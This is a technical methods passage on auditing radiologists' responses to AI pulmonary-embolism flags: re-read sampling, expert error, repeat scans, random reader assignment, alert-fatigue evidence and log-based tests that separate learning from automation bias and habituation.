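|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 120 | 100 | 25 | 1.2 | 30 |
| Accepted | 880 | 100 | 8 | 8.8 | 70 |

The correct rejection rate is 30 out of 100, or 30%. An auditor who forgot the weights would divide 25 by 33 and get 76%. In the first year of the same case, the unweighted figure would be about 95%, against a true rate of 90%. Leaving out the weights would therefore make a drop from 90% to 30% look like a drop from 95% to 76%.

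Most of the uncertainty in this example comes from the accepted flags. Finding 8 false flags among 100 accepted ones is compatible with a true share of about 3.5% to 15%, or 31 to 134 false flags in the whole period. The correct rejection rate could then be as high as 49% or as low as 18%. Re-reading more of the rejected flags would barely narrow that range, so most of the experts' time should go to accepted flags, even though rejected ones are more likely to be false.

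### How many flags to re-read

The number of false flags limits what the audit can detect. The auditor needs about 32 false flags from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the correct rejection rate from 90% to 60% at the 5% significance level. That means re-reading about 320 randomly chosen flags per period if one flag in ten is false, or about 160 if one in five is.

Detecting a smaller change, such as a fall from 90% to 80%, requires about 199 false flags per period, or roughly 2,000 flags in total at a PPV of 90%. The health system in the PE study averaged about 1,150 flags a year, so even re-reading every flag from two separate years would probably miss a change of that size. Changes in the wrong rejection rate are easier to detect because true flags are more common. The same 320 flags would include about 288 true ones, and detecting the fall from 23% to 10% in the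 over-trust case requires only about 122 true flags per period.

These calculations treat every decision as independent. If a few radiologists accept most of the false flags, the results depend heavily on whose flags are in the sample, and the auditor needs a larger sample. With 320 flags and 160 unflagged scans from each of two periods, and two experts reading each scan, the re-read takes 1,920 readings before any adjudication, which is substantial but manageable for a large health system.

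### When the experts are wrong or unsure

Experts also make mistakes, and even a low error rate can produce a false sign of automation bias. In the learning case, clinicians always reject 90% of false flags, while their wrong rejections fall from 210 to 30 per 1,000 flags. If the experts mislabel 5% of the true flags as false and 5% of the false flags as true, they will label 140 of every 1,000 flags as false, of which 45 are really true. Clinicians reject 96 of those 140 in the first year and 87 later, so the measured correct rejection rate falls from 69% to 62%.

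The measured rejection rate fell because some of the flags labeled false were real clots, which the clinicians had learned to accept. Their ability to reject false flags had not changed. This problem gets worse as PPV rises, because there are more true flags to mislabel and fewer that are actually false.

The auditor can mislabel fewer true flags by counting a flag as false only if both experts independently say so. If their errors were unrelated, about 2 true flags per 1,000 would be mislabelled instead of 45. But a blurred image may mislead both experts, so the auditor should also estimate the error rate from the repeated scans and the disagreements. The auditor should then calculate how large a fall these errors alone could produce.

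Published studies disagree on how consistently radiologists read these scans. They usually measure agreement with *kappa*, which is 0 when two readers agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. *Gallium-68 Ventilation/Perfusion PET-CT and CT Pulmonary Angiography for Pulmonary Embolism Diagnosis*, a small study, found an average kappa of only 0.39 for CT, mainly because readers disagreed about clots in the smallest arterial branches. *Interobserver Agreement between On-Call Radiology Resident and General Radiologist Interpretations* (Tamjeedi, Correa and colleagues, 2015) found a kappa of 0.81 across 694 scans. But it compared residents' initial reports with senior radiologists' final reports, and the seniors may have known what the residents had written.

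Kidson, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Incidental pulmonary embolism and the value of CT pulmonary angiography follow-up*, compared blinded experts' readings with a second scan. Radiologists at a UK hospital had reported an unexpected clot on routine scans, and 65 of the patients later had a scan designed to look for one. The experts saw only the original scans and could not decide in 10 cases. They matched the second scan in 49 of the other 55, a kappa of 0.78. Kidson and colleagues also give a figure of 0.96, but they calculated it after the experts had reconsidered the mismatches with both scans in front of them. An auditor planning a blinded re-read should expect a kappa closer to 0.78.

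Very small clots are a further difficulty because experts may agree on what the image shows and still disagree on whether to call it a PE. *When a test is too good*, an article on overdiagnosis, notes that CT can show gaps in vessels only 2–3 mm wide. Clots confined to these outer branches account for 15% of positive CT scans, and the article questions whether all of them need to be found. Experts also overturn these diagnoses most often. In *Overdiagnosis of pulmonary embolism by pulmonary CT angiography*, the three radiologists rejected 59.4% of the reported clots in the smallest branches and 26.8% of those in the next size up.

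The result can depend on how the auditor classifies doubtful findings. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 flags mark tiny, doubtful clots, and clinicians reject 80 of these in the first year but only 20 later. If the auditor counts these flags as true, the change looks like learning, because clinicians wrongly reject 60 fewer. If the auditor counts them as false, the change looks like automation bias, because clinicians wrongly accept 60 more.

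The experts should put borderline findings in a separate category. The auditor should then calculate both rejection rates three times, counting those findings as true, counting them as false, and leaving them out. If the conclusion changes between calculations, the audit has found a shift in how clinicians handle doubtful clots, and the hospital has to decide whether it wants those clots treated.

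Introducing AI can change the mix of diagnoses. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* found that the share of routine scans with a reported clot in a medium-sized branch rose from 0.08% to 0.42% after one hospital introduced AI. Some of the additional findings were probably real clots that radiologists used to miss, but a rise concentrated in one type of finding is a good reason to record vessel size for every flag.

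### Repeat scans, treatment and deaths

For PE, what happens to the patient afterwards is usually weaker evidence of whether a flag was right than another opinion on the same images.

**Repeat scans.** Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed 35,896 patients after their first scan with the AI, and only 1,375 (3.8%) had another scan with it within 30 days. (A caption in the paper gives 4,095 out of 84,640, which is the number of patients in the whole study, including those scanned before the AI was introduced.) Among the rescanned patients whose first flag the radiologist had rejected, the AI and the radiologist both found no clot on the repeat scan in 65.4% and both found one in 30.8%.

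Those percentages fit a group of about 26 patients, with 17 negative for both, 8 positive for both, and 1 in whom only the radiologist diagnosed a clot. The test statistics that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues report also fit that size. With so few patients, the true rate behind the 30.8% could easily be anywhere from 14% to 52%. The second scans also cover only about 3% of the roughly 940 flags that radiologists rejected.

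A second scan shows the patient's arteries on a later day, when an old clot may have dissolved or a new one formed. We therefore can't conclude from the second scans that 8 of the 26 rejections were missed clots and 17 were correct. When the AI and the radiologist had both found a clot on the first scan, they both found one again in only 36.1% of rescanned patients. If we judged those accepted flags by the second scan, nearly two-thirds would count as false. More likely, many of the clots had shrunk or disappeared with treatment.

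The second reading isn't independent of the first either. The same AI may repeat its mistake, and the radiologist sees its alert again, perhaps along with the earlier report. The AI and the radiologist could both mistake the same lymph node for a clot. In a hospital where radiologists increasingly defer to the AI, more of its repeated mistakes would become joint positives, making correct earlier rejections look wrong.

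Doctors are also more likely to rescan patients who get worse or whose first result was doubtful. Suppose radiologists reject 100 flags, of which 20 mark real clots. Doctors rescan half of the patients with a missed clot and 5% of the others. If every missed clot is still visible, 10 of the 14 rescans are positive, or 71%, although only 20% of the rejections were wrong.

Kidson and colleagues found strong selection of this kind. Doctors rescanned only 65 of the 260 patients with a reported clot, those whose original radiologist had sounded least sure. The second scan confirmed a clot in 52% of them. Blinded experts reviewed the patients who had no second scan and judged that 91% of them had a clot. Applying the 52% to all 260 patients would have greatly overestimated the number of false diagnoses.

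Rescanning habits may also change over time. In the PE study, the share of scans that were repeats within 30 days rose from 3.6% before the AI to 5.3% with it. More rescanning could uncover more missed clots even if radiologists missed no more than before. Repeat scans are therefore best used to find cases for the experts to examine. A different kind of test, done within a day or two, before a clot can change much, would be better evidence of whether the original flag was right than another CT read with the same AI.

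**Treatment** mostly reflects what the radiologist wrote. Doctors prescribe blood thinners because the report says there is a clot, so patients are treated after accepted false flags as well as true ones. *Clinical and imaging profiles of pulmonary embolism* describes 103 scans whose reports did not rule out an embolism. On review, 12 showed no clot, but doctors had given blood thinners to two-thirds of those patients.

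Deaths are easy to count but provide very little evidence about individual flags. In the PE study, the share of patients who died within 30 days of their first scan rose from 4.3% before the AI was introduced to 5.1% afterwards. The share who died within a year hardly changed, from 11.7% to 11.8%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as roughly unchanged, but the 30-day increase is about five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Emergency patients made up a larger share of scans in the later period, which also included the pandemic, so the increase isn't evidence that the AI caused harm.

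Comparing death rates could not show whether clinicians had learned or become biased, even if the rates were perfectly comparable. The fall in rejections changed the diagnosis of about 2 in every 100 patients scanned. Suppose all of them had real clots that radiologists would previously have missed, and treatment cut their risk of death from 30% to 10%. Overall mortality would then fall by only about 0.4 percentage points, half as much as it rose for other reasons. If all the extra diagnoses were false, some patients would die of bleeding, but overall mortality would probably change even less.

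Looking only at patients with rejected flags avoids this dilution but leaves too few deaths. About 190 rejected flags a year, with a 5% risk of death, would mean nine or ten deaths, many of them unrelated to a clot. In the study by Kidson and colleagues, 14% of patients with an unexpected clot died within 30 days, and where the records gave a cause, it was often advanced cancer.

### Comparing readers who receive patients by chance

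Later evidence is much more useful when patients' scans are randomly assigned to radiologists. With enough patients, each radiologist then has about the same proportion of sick patients, so lasting differences in their results must come from the radiologists. The auditor can then learn who is better at telling sick patients from healthy ones without knowing every patient's true diagnosis.

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, used this idea to study pneumonia diagnosis in US Veterans Health Administration emergency departments. The radiologist on duty there generally reads whatever X-ray comes next. The main analysis covered 4.66 million chest X-rays and 3,199 radiologists between 1999 and 2015.

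Chan and colleagues measured each radiologist's *diagnosis rate* and *miss rate*. The diagnosis rate is the share of patients diagnosed with pneumonia at the first visit. The miss rate is the share of all patients who left without that diagnosis but received it within the next 10 days. Both varied widely. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving a patient between the same percentiles of miss rates would raise the chance of a miss from 0.2% to 1.8%.

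If S is the share of patients who really have pneumonia, the two rates reveal the rest:

correct diagnoses = S − miss rate

unnecessary diagnoses = diagnosis rate − correct diagnoses

Chan and colleagues estimate S at 5.1%. Take two invented radiologists who read X-rays from the same stream of patients.

| Per 100 patients | Radiologist A | Radiologist B |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed | 9.0 | 12.0 |
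| Missed | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Correctly diagnosed | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Unnecessarily diagnosed | 4.4 | 8.4 |

B diagnoses more patients than A but also misses more cases. A lower cut-off can't explain this, because if the two were equally good at reading X-rays and B just required less evidence, B would have caught at least as many cases as A. So B must be less skilled. This conclusion doesn't depend on the estimate of S, as long as S is the same for both.

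The real radiologists followed the same pattern. After adjusting for patient characteristics, time and place, Chan and colleagues found that each additional diagnosis per 100 patients was associated with 0.29 additional misses. If radiologists had differed only in their cut-offs, each additional diagnosis would have reduced misses or left them unchanged.

To measure how much skill mattered, Chan and colleagues fitted a model like the earlier one for flags, in which evidence follows a bell curve and each radiologist has a cut-off. On average, radiologists behaved as if missing a case of pneumonia were 6.7 times as bad as diagnosing one unnecessarily. When missing a case is that much worse, it makes sense for a less skilled radiologist to diagnose more patients, to avoid missing the ones who are hard to identify.

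In the model, giving every radiologist the same skill would reduce variation in diagnosis rates by 39% and in miss rates by 78%. Giving them all the same view of the two errors would reduce variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and have no significant effect on misses. A hospital that saw only the diagnosis rates might try to make everyone use the same cut-off, which Chan and colleagues estimate could leave patients worse off.

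The method relies on several assumptions:

- **Chance decides who reads each scan**, once the analysis accounts for the hospital, hour, weekday and month. Chan and colleagues checked this with 77 characteristics of patients and X-ray orders. These strongly predicted whether a patient would be diagnosed but only weakly predicted whether the assigned radiologist was one who diagnosed often. In the 44 local units where patients' ages were evenly spread across radiologists, the other characteristics were better balanced too, and the main result was slightly stronger, at 0.34 additional misses.
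- **Missed cases come to light.** The model assumes that patients with untreated pneumonia develop clear symptoms and return. Some may go to another hospital, and others may develop pneumonia only after the first visit. Chan and colleagues allowed for late cases in the model, and their main findings held when they looked only at patients who relied heavily on veterans' hospitals.
- **The evidence has roughly the assumed shape.** The discovery that skill varies doesn't need this, but the 39% and 78% do.

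The model also can't explain why a radiologist has a particular cut-off. Chan and colleagues attribute the part of the cut-off that skill does not explain to "preferences", but point out that radiologists' mistaken beliefs about their own skill would have the same effect. In a study of AI flags, the estimate would also include the effects of trust in the AI and fear of liability.

### Repeating the comparison by year of exposure

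To apply this to a falling rejection rate, the auditor can again compare radiologists with different amounts of exposure who read flagged scans at the same site in the same month, as in the previous section. If scans are assigned to readers at random, newcomers and experienced users receive the same mix of true and false flags, so the auditor can compare their misses as well as their rejection rates.

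For each level of exposure, the auditor calculates how many flags radiologists accept and how many clots they miss per 1,000 flags. Suppose newcomers accept 700 flags and experienced users accept 880, for rejection rates of 30% and 12%. Each additional acceptance of a true flag prevents a missed clot, so the drop in missed clots equals the number of true flags among the 180 additional acceptances.

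The table uses the earlier examples, in which newcomers reject 210 true flags and 90 false ones.

| What changes with exposure | Missed clots avoided | Additional false flags accepted | Share of additional acceptances that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians recognise more real clots | 180 | 0 | 100% |
| They lower the cut-off but keep the same skill | 157 | 23 | 87% |
| They accept 60% of flags without looking | 126 | 54 | 70% |
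| They over-trust the AI | 120 | 60 | 67% |

Missed clots fall in every row, so a fall alone doesn't show that clinicians have learned. A better measure is the share of true flags among the additional flags they accept. Of the 300 flags that newcomers reject, 70% are true, so clinicians who accepted some of those at random would get a share of about 70%. If the measured share is close to 70% or lower, experience has not helped them choose which additional flags to accept, which suggests automation bias, habituation or lost skill. A share near 100% is good evidence of better reading.

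A share of 87% suggests that the cut-off has dropped, and the auditor still has to judge whether it has dropped too far.

Finding enough missed clots is difficult. The PE study had only about 26 rescanned patients with rejected flags over five years, far too few to split into groups by exposure. Using all scans would give more data, but roughly nine in ten have no flag, so they would add little evidence about how radiologists respond to flags. If only a third of missed clots are ever discovered, improved reading that prevents 180 misses will appear to prevent only 60.

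The blinded re-read solves this problem by counting missed clots directly, whether or not the patient came back. It also shows which accepted flags were false, which Chan and colleagues could not observe for pneumonia. Ribers and Ullrich had a similar advantage from their laboratory results, so they could separate skill from priorities without random assignment by comparing doctors' decisions on patients with similar predicted risk. An auditor could do the same with flags, using the AI's raw score and the patient's records to predict which are true. But if some radiologists receive harder cases in ways the records don't capture, they will look less skilled than they are, a bias that random assignment protects against.

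Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan a similar analysis to estimate how the AI affects radiologists' skill and how radiologists balance missed clots against unnecessary diagnoses. They have collected 60 control variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and risk factors, to check whether assignment is close to random. They expect the case for near-random assignment to be strongest in the emergency department.

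### When the AI reorders the queue

The AI in the PE study moves flagged scans to the top of the queue, which could make the assignment of scans to radiologists less random. Before the rollout, a scan might wait for whichever radiologist reached it. Afterwards, a flagged scan goes to whoever is free, and a department may send urgent cases to its chest specialists. If specialists receive more of the difficult flags, they may make more errors than their colleagues even though they are better readers.

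The timing data suggest this happened less often than the design implies. Radiologists had nearly always opened the case before the alert appeared, so the alert could rarely have determined who opened the scan. But a radiologist who sees an alert might pass the case to a colleague, who then signs the report. The auditor should therefore attribute scans both ways, to the radiologist who first opened each one and to the one who signed the report, and check whether the results differ.

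The auditor can test for broken assignment directly:

1. For each scan, calculate how often its radiologist rejects flags on all the other scans. Leaving out the scan in question prevents a patient's own result from influencing the measure.
2. Check whether the patient's characteristics predict that figure, after accounting for site, hour, weekday and month. Include the AI's raw score and the size and position of the flagged spot, because these are what would make a flag urgent or difficult.
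3. Run the test separately for flagged and unflagged scans, before and after rollout. For the period before rollout, use the flags from the silent baseline.

If the characteristics of flagged scans predict which radiologist reads them only after the rollout, and those of unflagged scans never do, the reordered queue is the likely cause. If the characteristics of flagged scans predict the radiologist in both periods, assignment was never random. With enough data, even trivial imbalances become statistically significant, so the auditor should also estimate how much they matter. Chan and colleagues did this by predicting misses from patient characteristics alone. In the full sample, each additional diagnosis per 100 patients was associated with 0.10 additional predicted misses. In the 44 better-balanced units, it was associated with only 0.02 additional predicted misses, compared with 0.34 actual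 ones.

If the test fails, the auditor can limit the analysis to scans that a radiologist opened before the alert appeared, provided these pass the same test. The auditor can also compare otherwise similar shifts with more and less experienced teams, instead of comparing individual readers. Patients don't choose which radiologists are on duty when they arrive, and the AI can't change the roster by moving a scan up the queue. Comparing shifts is less precise because several radiologists share each one, but it doesn't depend on which of them picked up the flagged scan.

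## Looking for habituation in records of how flags are handled

A blinded re-read can show that clinicians accept more false flags than before, but not whether they examined those flags first. Evidence of whether they did comes mostly from software logs and helps separate habituation from automation bias.

### Why the direction of change is no guide

Someone responding by routine tends to give the easiest answer. For most alerts in electronic health records, that means dismissing them. A warning about a drug interaction interrupts the doctor, who can remove it with one click, so habituation raises the rejection rate. Hospitals call this *alert fatigue*. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that in 2023, staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from a widely used sepsis model. The model also raised many false alarms, so ignoring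 its alerts may have been partly sensible.

The easiest response to a flag on a scan depends on the software and the department. If radiologists see the alert before they read the scan and have to justify contradicting it, accepting it is easiest, and habituation lowers the rejection rate. If the alert arrives after they have formed a view, it is easiest to ignore it and report what they had already planned to. The rejection rate would then drift towards the rate at which they would have rejected flags during the silent baseline, so it could rise or fall.

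The auditor should therefore look for two other signs of habituation: clinicians examining each flag less, and their decisions depending less on what the images show.

### What studies of hospital alerts found

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for why clinicians ignore alerts. One was overload, in which clinicians receive more alerts than they can sort through. The other was desensitisation, in which they respond less to a particular alert the longer they have seen it. The data covered 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013, and included about 1.27 million reminders (to offer a vaccine, for example) and 326,000 drug alerts.

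The results favoured overload as the explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each 5-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. The number of patients they saw made no difference.

The test of desensitisation was much weaker, because only six new reminders had enough data to follow over time. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for just one of them, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65. Many of those patients had probably got the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to clinical trial recruitment alerts fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

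When clinicians overrode a reminder, they overrode later repeats for the same patient 87.9% of the time, compared with 51.9% when they accepted the first one. The difference could come from habit or from clinical judgment, since a good reason to decline a reminder may well still apply when it repeats months later.

Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, tried to measure habit itself. They followed a new alert at a Singapore hospital campus from the day it went live. The alert asked doctors whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter and reappeared each time a doctor opened the patient's record until someone answered. The 1,152 physicians received 66,049 alerts and dismissed 91.2% of them. They dismissed 72.5% within three seconds and 13.2% within one second, hardly long enough to read the text. The average time to handle an alert fell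 from 5.9 seconds at a physician's first exposure to 2.4 seconds at the 60th.

Wang and colleagues gave each physician a habit strength, H, which started at zero and changed after every alert:

new H = old H + α × (a − old H)

Here a is 1 if the physician dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and α sets how fast habits form. With α at 0.05, a physician who dismisses every alert reaches an H of 0.40 after 10 alerts and 0.95 after 60. Wang and colleagues compared each physician's decisions at different levels of H. When H was one standard deviation higher, the odds of dismissing the next alert were roughly 64% to 81% higher, depending on α. The association held at every rank, from intern to specialist.

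H is a running average of past dismissals, though, so anything that makes a physician dismiss several alerts in a row will produce the same association. The alert's design guaranteed such runs, because a dismissed alert kept coming back until the physician answered it, and each patient triggered about 35 alerts on average. The fall in handling time is also measured across different groups, since physicians received an average of 57 alerts and many never reached a 60th. Wang and colleagues say that their study can't establish habit as the cause.

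Alerts that don't interrupt the doctor can also lose their effect. Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, studied 2.7 million drug alerts to 993 doctors at a Seoul hospital over 18 months. The alerts appeared beneath the prescription as the doctor typed, and the doctor could carry on. Doctors overrode 61.9% of the alerts. The trend turned upwards at month 12, and the rate averaged 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve.

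Overrides rose more among doctors who received more alerts, as expected with habituation. But the number of alerts also rose after the first year, and the supplier updated the drug rules every month. A doctor at the upper quartile received about 75 alerts a week, compared with 15 at the lower quartile. If habituation depends on how many alerts a doctor has seen, the doctor receiving more should have changed about five times sooner. An increase across the hospital at around the same time fits a calendar event at least as well as it fits habituation. Cha and colleagues did not assess whether the overrides were appropriate.

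### From drug rules to AI flags

A drug alert applies a fixed rule, so a repeat for the same patient and prescription usually contains nothing new, and a doctor may lose nothing by dismissing it unread. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that US clinicians dismissed 57.6 million alerts about adverse drug events in 2014, about 5.5 million of them inappropriately, which would mean that roughly nine in ten dismissals were justified.

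AI flags all look the same, but each refers to a different scan, and any flag could be wrong. The radiologist also has to report whether a clot is present, whereas a doctor can dismiss the catheter alert without deciding anything. Dismissal rates for drug alerts are therefore a poor guide to how often radiologists would reject flags out of habit.

According to the research that Wang and colleagues draw on, people form habits when the same cue keeps appearing and the same response keeps working. This probably applies to clinicians reviewing AI flags too. If 90% of the flags are true, accepting them is the response that keeps working.

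It is less clear whether radiologists see enough flags to form a habit. The clinicians in the New York study typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, while even very busy radiologists in the PE study saw an estimated 39 PE flags. But Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also report that 148 radiologists received an average of 702 AI notifications each, or about 104,000 in total. That is 18 times the number of PE flags in the data, so the count must include repeat notifications or ones about something other than PE flags. An auditor studying habituation should count all alerts that look alike on the screen, whatever disease they concern.

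One published record of responses to an AI alert over time shows no habituation, but each nurse saw few alerts. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes an alert shown to nurses in two emergency departments in San Diego. Nurses closed only 5.9% of alerts without giving a response, and the pattern of responses stayed consistent over five months. Each nurse saw an average of 1.65 alerts a month, or about eight over the whole period.

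Longer use does not always make clinicians less critical. *A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) sorted 67 hospital studies by how long the system had been in use. Studies done two to five years after launch often found that clinicians combined the advice with their own judgement and rejected what didn't fit. The three studies cited for this finding covered systems that followed fixed rules for insulin doses, antibiotics and chemotherapy. Most of the evidence in the review came from surveys and interviews, which can miss habits that clinicians don't notice in themselves. Few studies followed one system over time, and the review excluded 196 otherwise suitable papers because they did not report how long after launch they collected their data.

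### What to measure in the logs

No single log measure identifies habituation, because each can change for other reasons.

| Measure | Expected change with habituation | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the flagged images | Falls, even for difficult flags | Expertise, faster software |
| Whether the clinician opened the evidence | Opened less often | The alert itself now shows enough |
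| Runs of identical responses | Longer than the overall rate would produce | Similar cases arriving together |
| How closely decisions follow the evidence | Less closely | The remaining flags are harder to judge |

**Time** is useful only if the software records it precisely. In the PE study's log, every radiologist's interactions with the AI's image average exactly one minute, so the log can't show whether anyone spent less time looking. The time from ordering a scan to diagnosis, which averages 3.6 hours, can't show this either, because it includes waiting for the scan and for a free radiologist. Those waits would hide a one-minute change in how long someone examined a flag.

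**Opening the evidence** depends on the type of alert. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* tracked what primary care physicians did after opening 616 alerts that did not interrupt their work. They went straight to the patient's record after 33.8% of all the alerts, 28.1% of those that only gave information, and 54.8% of those that recommended a medication. If a hospital's mix shifts towards information-only alerts, its physicians will seem to be checking less. The auditor should compare alerts of the same type and record what each alert displays, because a clear preview image may make opening the full evidence unnecessary.

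**Runs of identical responses** become more common whenever the rejection rate falls. If a clinician accepts each flag independently with 70% probability, the chance of 20 acceptances in a row is less than 0.1%. At 88% it is about 8%. To allow for this, the auditor can shuffle the order of each clinician's decisions within a period and check whether the real sequence has longer runs than the shuffled ones. The shuffling should swap decisions only between flags of similar difficulty, so that a series of obvious clots doesn't look like a habit. A clinician who accepts nearly everything by routine may still pass this test, because there are too few rejections for their order to reveal much.

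Measuring **how closely decisions follow the evidence** requires a rating of how convincing each flag is. The AI's raw score is the easiest to obtain, but if clinicians can see it, decisions that follow it may just reflect deference. The AI also sometimes gives a high score to a lymph node, so a radiologist who learns to recognise that mistake will follow the score less closely while reading better. Ratings by blinded experts avoid both problems, and the re-read described earlier can provide them.

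### A regression whose slope can change

The auditor can test whether decisions follow the evidence less closely as exposure grows:

log-odds of rejection = α_i + β_t + δ × E + (γ + λ × E) × z

E is the clinician's exposure, such as the logarithm of the number of flags seen so far, and z measures how strongly the experts' ratings count against the flag. As in the event-study regression, α_i accounts for lasting differences, here between clinicians, and β_t for changes that affect everyone. The slope γ measures how strongly a newcomer's decisions follow the evidence, and λ measures how that changes with exposure. If λ is zero and δ is negative, clinicians have come to accept flags more readily overall but distinguish between them as well as before. A negative λ means that their decisions have come to depend less on the case, and a positive λ suggests that they have become better at reading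 the cases.

In the invented example below, experts rate half of the flags as doubtful and half as convincing. The odds ratio compares the odds of rejecting a doubtful flag with the odds of rejecting a convincing one.

| | Doubtful flags rejected | Convincing flags rejected | All flags rejected | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 50% | 10% | 30% | 9 |
| Later: lower cut-off only | 21% | 3% | 12% | 9 |
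| Later: 60% accepted without looking | 20% | 4% | 12% | 6 |
| Later: decisions barely follow the images | 15% | 9% | 12% | 2 |
| Later: better reading | 23% | 1% | 12% | 30 |

The regression uses log-odds because a change in percentages could be mistaken for habituation. When clinicians only lower their cut-off for accepting flags, the gap in rejection rates between doubtful and convincing flags shrinks from 40 percentage points to 18, but the odds ratio stays at about 9.

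Even so, the regression is bad at detecting the most plausible kind of habituation. Clinicians who accept 60% of flags without looking produce almost the same figures as clinicians who have lowered their cut-off. With 1,000 flags in each period, a fall in the odds ratio from 9 to 6 could easily be due to chance.

Adding the log makes habituation much easier to separate from a lower cut-off. Suppose the log reliably records which flags clinicians examined. The habituated clinicians examined 400 of 1,000 flags and rejected 120 of those, or 30%, as in the first year. The clinicians with a lower cut-off examined all 1,000 and rejected 12%. A difference that large would be obvious with a few hundred flags.

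Clinicians choose which flags to examine, and probably choose the ones that look doubtful at a glance. That would raise the rejection rate among examined flags even if nothing else changed. The auditor should therefore compare examined flags that experts rated as equally convincing.

### Hovering over alerts in the PE study

The only usable measure of engagement in the PE study is whether radiologists moved the pointer over the AI's key image before signing the report. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues divided 153 radiologists into four groups by how often they did this when the AI flagged a PE.

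| Group | Flags hovered over | Flags accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest engagement | 8.3% | 80.9% |
| Second | 17.8% | 87.7% |
| Third | 26.3% | 90.9% |
| Highest engagement | 44.5% | 80.8% |

The researchers suggest that radiologists disagree with the AI in two ways. Those in the lowest group may rely on their own reading and skip the alert ("passive bypass"), while those in the highest group may inspect the AI's evidence and find reasons to reject it ("active vetting").

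The radiologists who looked at the AI's evidence least didn't accept the most flags, which suggests that routine acceptance doesn't explain most of the differences between radiologists. But hovering measures attention to the AI's image, and a radiologist can study the scan closely without hovering over the alert. The comparison is also between different people over the whole period, so it can't show whether anyone examined flags less as time passed.

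The pattern might be partly due to chance. The published test statistic (F = 3.10, p = 0.029) implies a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points in acceptance rates within a group, so each group's average has a margin of error of about ±6 points. The study also compared responses to flags by shift, weekend, emergency status, gender, experience and scan volume. Across seven independent comparisons, at least one p-value this low would occur by chance about 19% of the time.

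If the pattern is real, it has other possible explanations. Disagreement may cause hovering rather than result from it. Radiologists had nearly always opened the case before the alert arrived, and one who had seen no clot would have more reason to check what the AI had marked than one who had already found it. Radiologists who often disagreed with the AI would then hover more, even if the AI's image never changed their minds.

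The group with the lowest engagement may have rejected flags often because of when its members worked. A radiologist who left in 2020 worked during the months when rejection rates were highest, with an earlier interface that may have made hovering less convenient. Low engagement and frequent rejection would go together without either causing the other. Comparing radiologists within the same site and year would test this.

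The auditor can also check the researchers' two explanations against the re-read and the silent baseline:

- If radiologists in the lowest group really bypass the alert, they should reject flags about as often as they would have without the AI.
- If those in the highest group are vetting flags effectively, more of their rejections should be correct than other radiologists' rejections.
- If disagreement causes hovering, a radiologist's early drafts should already lack a clot on the flags they go on to hover over and reject.

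The most informative analysis of habituation would follow each radiologist over time. It would show whether radiologists became less likely to hover over a flag as they saw more of them, and whether the fall in rejections occurred mainly among flags that nobody had hovered over.

The study's figures on reporting speed add little. Radiologists finished reports on flagged scans in an average of 30 minutes when they hovered and 52 minutes when they didn't. The median saving for an individual radiologist was only 1.4 minutes, so a few very long delays account for most of the difference in averages.

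### When faster handling means expertise

Experienced readers also work faster. A radiologist who has seen a hundred lymph nodes under the heat map may need only a few seconds to recognise the next one, and a physician who knows the catheter alert by heart has no reason to read it again. The auditor should therefore expect average handling time to fall with learning as well as with habituation.

The difference should lie in where clinicians save the time. In this invented example, 80% of flags are clear and 20% are doubtful.

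| | Time on clear flags | Time on doubtful flags | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 40 seconds | 90 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Later, with expertise | 15 seconds | 80 seconds | 28 seconds |
| Later, with habituation | 28 seconds | 28 seconds | 28 seconds |

Experts save time on clear flags but still slow down for doubtful ones, while habituated clinicians treat all flags alike. Experts may also speed up on doubtful flags, because some no longer seem doubtful to them, so the auditor has to check accuracy too. Clinicians who handle doubtful flags faster and still reject the false ones have become more efficient. If they now accept more of the false ones, they probably needed the time they no longer spend.

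Review time should include any time the radiologist spent on the flagged part of the scan before the alert appeared. Otherwise, a radiologist who found a clot unaided and then confirmed the alert in two seconds would look careless. Logs also can't show whether someone was looking at the image on the screen, which is one reason researchers use eye tracking in experiments.

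## Testing clinicians with wrong flags and with the AI switched off

In an experiment, the auditor can decide which flags are false instead of waiting for the AI to make mistakes. Clinicians read archived scans on which experts have already reached a verdict, and some of the flags they see mark clots that aren't there. The share of these false flags that clinicians reject directly measures the correct rejection rate. In a separate test, the same clinicians read similar scans with the AI switched off to measure their skill.

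Neither testing clinicians with wrong flags nor testing them with the AI switched off is enough alone. Clinicians who reject fewer false flags than before may trust the AI more, or they may no longer recognise a lymph node without help.

### What each explanation predicts

In this invented example, clinicians start with a d' (the skill measure introduced earlier) of 2.0, both with and without flags. By a later test, their rejection rate has fallen for one of four reasons. The last column assumes that 90% of flags in live work are true.

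| | d' without AI | d' with flags | False flags rejected | True flags rejected | Rejection rate in live work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 2.0 | 2.0 | 84% | 16% | 23% |
| Later: better reading | 3.0 | 3.0 | 84% | 2% | 10% |
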